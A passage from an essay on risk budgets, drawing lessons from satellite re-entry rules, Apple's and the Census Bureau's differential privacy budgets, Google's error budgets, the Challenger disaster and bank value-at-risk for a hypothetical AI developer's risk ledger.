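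If that figure is right, the FAA's estimate is far too high for the newer satellites. But the figure comes from models and laboratory tests, and confirming it from the record alone would take 300 million re-entries without a casualty. SpaceX (2026) went further in a status report, claiming "no calculable risk to life on the ground", which would go into a ledger as zero.

SpaceX has also applied to operate up to a million satellites as data centres in orbit. If each lasted five years and then re-entered, 200,000 would come down every year. The fleet would meet the per-satellite limit whether each re-entry had a 1 in 10,000 or a 1 in 100 million chance of causing a casualty, but on average it would cause 20 casualties a year at the higher risk and one every 500 years at the lower.

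The Secure World Foundation's *Comments on Starcloud's Orbital Data Center Application* (2026) made a similar point about another company's plan for 88,000 satellites, and asked for an analysis of the whole system. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American commercial satellites, makes the decision. In a 2026 order, the FCC kept its existing limit on casualty risk and declined to add special rules for large constellations. It called such rules premature because neither it nor NASA had defined "large".

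The per-satellite limit has advantages. An operator can show before launch that it complies, without knowing what its competitors will do. A yearly total would have to be shared out, which the FAA says would be difficult. The first applicants might take all of it, or everyone might get an equal share, and nobody knows in which year a given satellite will come down. The risk to any one person would also be less than 1 in 10 billion a year, even with 0.6 expected casualties, and the FAA considers individual risk the better measure for events this rare.

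An AI developer has an easier task because it controls its own traffic. It can set the total risk it will allow for the year and divide that by the number of interactions it expects, so the permitted failure probability per interaction halves when traffic doubles. A regulator that wanted to limit the combined risk from all developers would face the same questions as the FAA.

### A budget that starts again every day

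Apple collects statistics from its customers' devices, such as which emoji they use, and each device adds noise to the data before sending it. *Privacy Loss in Apple’s Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017), an outside study of the software, found that each piece of data had an epsilon of only 1 or 2, but that the system allowed a total of 16 a day across four uses. An epsilon of 16 lets an attacker's odds shift by a factor of nearly 9 million. Apple also renewed the budget every day, so the possible loss grew by 16 for each day since the user had opted in, reaching 480 after a month and 5,840 after a year.

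The small figure was correct for one piece of data and the daily figure for one day, but neither limited how much privacy a customer could lose over the years they owned the device. Access Now, a digital rights group, argued that a privacy budget has to be permanent to be meaningful.

Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview* later published the epsilon for each contribution and the number of contributions a device may send per day. This was an improvement, but the numbers were not small. One emoji report a day at an epsilon of 4 and two reports on typed words at 8 each add up to 20 a day for those two uses alone. Access Now replied that privacy loss still had no long-run limit, and that Apple kept the data for up to three months, long enough to use several weeks of one person's reports in the same analysis.

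Apple's defence is that it attaches no identifiers to the reports, so nobody can collect one person's contributions over time. This is the best argument for a daily reset, but it makes the protection depend on both the noise and Apple's promise not to link the reports. In 2022, Andrea Gadotti, Florimond Houssiau and colleagues at Imperial College London studied an attacker who has a user's noisy reports. The attacker sorts the possible answers into groups, such as emoji by skin tone, and uses repeated reports to work out which group the user prefers. The researchers concluded that such attacks are a concern at epsilons as large as Apple's.

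The hypothetical assistant's risk of severe harm is 0.1% per day, 6% per version and 31% per year. A developer who can choose which figure to report will probably choose the daily one. Developers should have to report all three, along with the total risk for as long as the harm can last.

### A limit that rises to meet demand

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census and then raised the privacy budget twice within a few months. The figures below are for the data states use to redraw electoral districts.

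| Version | Total epsilon | Factor by which an attacker's odds could shift (ignoring δ) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier test data | 4.5 | 90 |
| Test data, April 2021 | 12.2 | 199,000 |
| Final setting, June 2021 | 19.61 | 328 million |

The final epsilon is just over four times the first, but the odds factor is 3.6 million times as large. The Census Bureau warned readers in *New Demonstration Data Will Feature Higher Privacy-loss Budget, Satisfies Redistricting Accuracy Targets* (2021) that each additional unit of epsilon is an exponential increase.

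The Census Bureau had strong reasons for the first increase. According to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*, users had found significant distortions in earlier test data for small areas and for race and ethnicity. Such errors could affect redistricting and enforcement of the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. The Bureau therefore set an accuracy target based on cases from the Department of Justice. In any area with at least 500 people, the figure for the largest racial or ethnic group had to be within five percentage points of the census count at least 95% of the time.

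The second increase is harder to justify, because the Census Bureau (2021) had announced in April that the data at a budget of 12.2 already met or exceeded its targets. Users then asked for more accuracy. In June the Census Bureau (2021) announced the final setting of 19.61, citing improved accuracy for towns, tribal areas, and race and ethnicity statistics. The Census Bureau's *Disclosure Avoidance System Production Parameters Metrics* shows that most of the extra budget went to population totals and counts of race by ethnicity. The final setting covers only the redistricting data, and later tables from the same census needed additional budget.

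The Bureau could fairly answer that it had to provide both accuracy and confidentiality, and couldn't know how large a budget accuracy would require until it had run the tests. It also published each increase, so anyone could object. The odds factor describes the strongest attacker the theory allows, and a real attacker would probably learn much less. Still, 19.61 is nearly three times the level that Küchler and colleagues consider the limit of a meaningful guarantee. At that level, the budget mainly reflects a decision about accuracy, and the argument that the data are private depends on how well actual attacks perform.

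The developer of the invented assistant would feel the same pressure. Its limit is 0.01 severe failures a year and its best estimate is 0.365, so the easiest way to comply is to raise the limit to 0.4. The developer could guard against this by writing down, before the year begins, what evidence would justify an increase, and by giving the decision to someone who isn't responsible for growth or revenue. The old limit should stay in the record beside the new one. An increase could also take effect only in the following year, so that a team couldn't use it to justify a launch that would exceed the current limit.

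### Spending what is left

*Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes an *error budget* that they intend to spend. The budget is the amount of failure a service is allowed over a stated period. If the target is for 99.9% of requests to succeed in a quarter, the other 0.1% may fail. The product team can keep releasing new features while some of the budget remains. If outages use it up, releases stop until the service is reliable again. This rule settles an old argument between the people who want to ship features and those who have to keep the service running.

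Google sometimes deliberately causes failures in order to use up the allowance. Its internal locking service, Chubby, was so reliable that other teams built products that couldn't work without it, so its rare outages took those products down too. If Chubby has too few failures in a quarter, engineers switch it off for a while so that teams find out if they depend on it too heavily.

Error budgets work for outages because a failed request usually delays the user by only a few seconds, and trying again fixes the problem. Failed requests are much alike and engineers can count them directly, so they know how much of the budget is left. Beyond a certain point, users don't notice further improvement because their own phones and networks fail more often than the service does. Accepting some failures also lets the company release software faster.

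Hardly any of this is true of severe harm. Suppose the assistant's developer had used only 0.004 of its 0.01 budget by late December. According to the event tree, the remaining 0.006 would allow 86 minutes of service without the filter. No reasonable person would think the developer was entitled to those minutes. The 0.006 is an estimate and may not exist, and a single attack would use 100 times the whole year's budget.

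British safety law suits this case better because it requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which the courts take to mean until the burden of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. A developer that combined a risk limit with this duty would have to keep reducing risk even below the limit, rather than use up the remainder. It could still have an error budget that it is free to use up for slow answers, outages and needless refusals. Its moderate failures belong under the stricter rule because they can cause illness, which a user can't undo by asking again.

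### Twenty-four safe flights

On 28 January 1986, the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber seals, called O-rings, in a joint of one booster rocket. Several earlier flights had come back with damaged seals, and each time NASA kept flying.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, asked how likely people at NASA had thought a disaster was on any given flight. Working engineers put the chance at around 1 in 100, and managers put it as low as 1 in 100,000. At the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expected to lose only one.

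*Challenger*'s last flight came after 24 successful shuttle flights, too few to show whether the risk per flight was 1 in 100,000, as managers believed, or 1 in 100. The chance of 24 successes in a row was 99.98% at the lower risk and 79% at the higher one. The record favoured the managers' figure by a factor of only 1.27, and was consistent with a risk of up to about 12% per flight. By the time the shuttles retired in 2011, NASA had lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

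Feynman especially criticized how officials had interpreted the damaged seals. On one flight, a seal had eroded by a third of its radius, and officials took this to mean a safety factor of three. But the design did not allow for any erosion. The damage showed that the engineers didn't understand the joint, so it was a reason to trust the estimates less.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed NASA's own procedures, contrary to the popular account that they had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. When a booster seal came back from a flight damaged, the engineers analysed it, found that some safety margin remained and classed the problem as an acceptable risk. That decision then became the standard for judging the next damaged seal. Vaughan called this the *normalization of deviance*. The evening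 before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the seals had flown. NASA managers challenged their data, the engineers couldn't prove that the cold was dangerous, and the company withdrew its advice.

Vaughan's account is the more worrying one for anyone who keeps a risk ledger. A manager's overly optimistic estimate is fairly simple to correct, but at NASA the standard slipped even though the paperwork was in order. Software can get worse in a similar way, through a series of updates that are each acceptable.

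A good record is still evidence, but NASA gave too much weight to a short record and counted near misses as successes. A developer can avoid the second error by logging near misses separately and comparing them with its original forecast. In the event tree, between three and four dangerous answers a year get past the filter, and the review team stops nine attackers in ten. If twice as many dangerous answers got past the filter, there would still be a 48% chance of a year without an attack, so a developer that counted only attacks could miss that the risk had doubled.

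### One number for everything

Before the financial crisis of 2008, large banks summarized their trading risk in a figure called *value-at-risk*. A one-day value-at-risk of $100 million at the 99% level means the bank should lose more than that on only 1 trading day in 100. It doesn't show how much more, a flaw it shares with the 95% cut-off in Mohammadi's design. But some of the largest losses in the crisis came from positions that the figure barely included.

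The Swiss bank UBS held tens of billions of dollars in "super senior" slices of bundled mortgage debt, which would lose money only after all the other slices had been wiped out. In its 2008 report to shareholders on its losses, UBS said it had insured many of these holdings against the first few per cent of losses and then treated them as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its value-at-risk. The value-at-risk model also relied on five years of price data, mostly from good times. UBS lost $18.7 billion on American mortgages in 2007, about half of it on super senior holdings. As with the agent actions whose risks were misestimated, the total was wrong because the individual risk figures were wrong.

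Precise figures can make people less likely to suspect such gaps. In August 2007, David Viniar, the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs, said that the bank was seeing market moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If market moves followed a bell curve, even one such day would occur less than once in 10^130 days on average, so it is far more likely that the model was wrong.

A single total also lets an organisation trade one kind of harm for another. Suppose the assistant's developer counted one person harmed for each moderate failure and 10,000 for each severe one. The yearly total would be 36,500 from moderate failures plus 3,650 from severe ones. If the developer cut wrong answers about medicines by a tenth, it could double the risk of an attack without changing the total. Fewer wrong answers would be welcome, but they would not protect the people an attack would harm.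 Separate limits for the two kinds of failure, as in the sample ledger entry, prevent this trade.

Goldman also provides the best defence of value-at-risk. Joe Nocera reported in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2009 that in December 2006 several of the bank's indicators, including value-at-risk, suggested that something was wrong. Its mortgage business had been losing money day after day. Managers treated the value-at-risk figure as a reason to ask questions. They met, reviewed the positions and decided to reduce them, months before the market collapsed.

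Banking regulators have since agreed to replace value-at-risk with expected shortfall in their rules for trading. Expected shortfall better reflects the size of the worst losses, but it still leaves out any position that somebody has entered as zero. A ledger therefore needs to list, next to its total, everything it omits or counts as zero, and why. Tests based on imagined disasters also help, because they don't depend on the past few years having been typical.

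### The total nobody adds up

A fair objection to keeping a risk ledger is that a bad one can be worse than none. UBS might have examined its mortgage holdings more closely if its risk figure had been less reassuring. This danger is the best reason for the list of omissions. But going without a ledger would not have made the holdings any safer, and somebody would still have had to add them up to see how large they were.

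The 2010 census had no running total of privacy risk, and its published tables let researchers reconstruct individual records. The older methods that protected it had no epsilon, so there was no budget for anyone to criticise. The Census Bureau's *Preliminary Research into Alternatives and Supplements to Differential Privacy* recounts that the Bureau's own researchers discovered the weakness in 2017, after the tables had been public for years. For the 2020 census, critics could argue about the epsilon of 19.61 before the Bureau released the data. Similarly, Apple's critics could multiply its daily epsilon of 16 by the number of days only because its software contained a budget.

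A ledger can be useful even when its numbers are poor. Suppose the developer's estimate of 0.365 severe failures a year could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The chance of at least one severe failure in a year would then be between 3.6% and 97%. That whole range lies above the developer's limit of 1%, so the developer already knows it has to restrict the service or make it safer.
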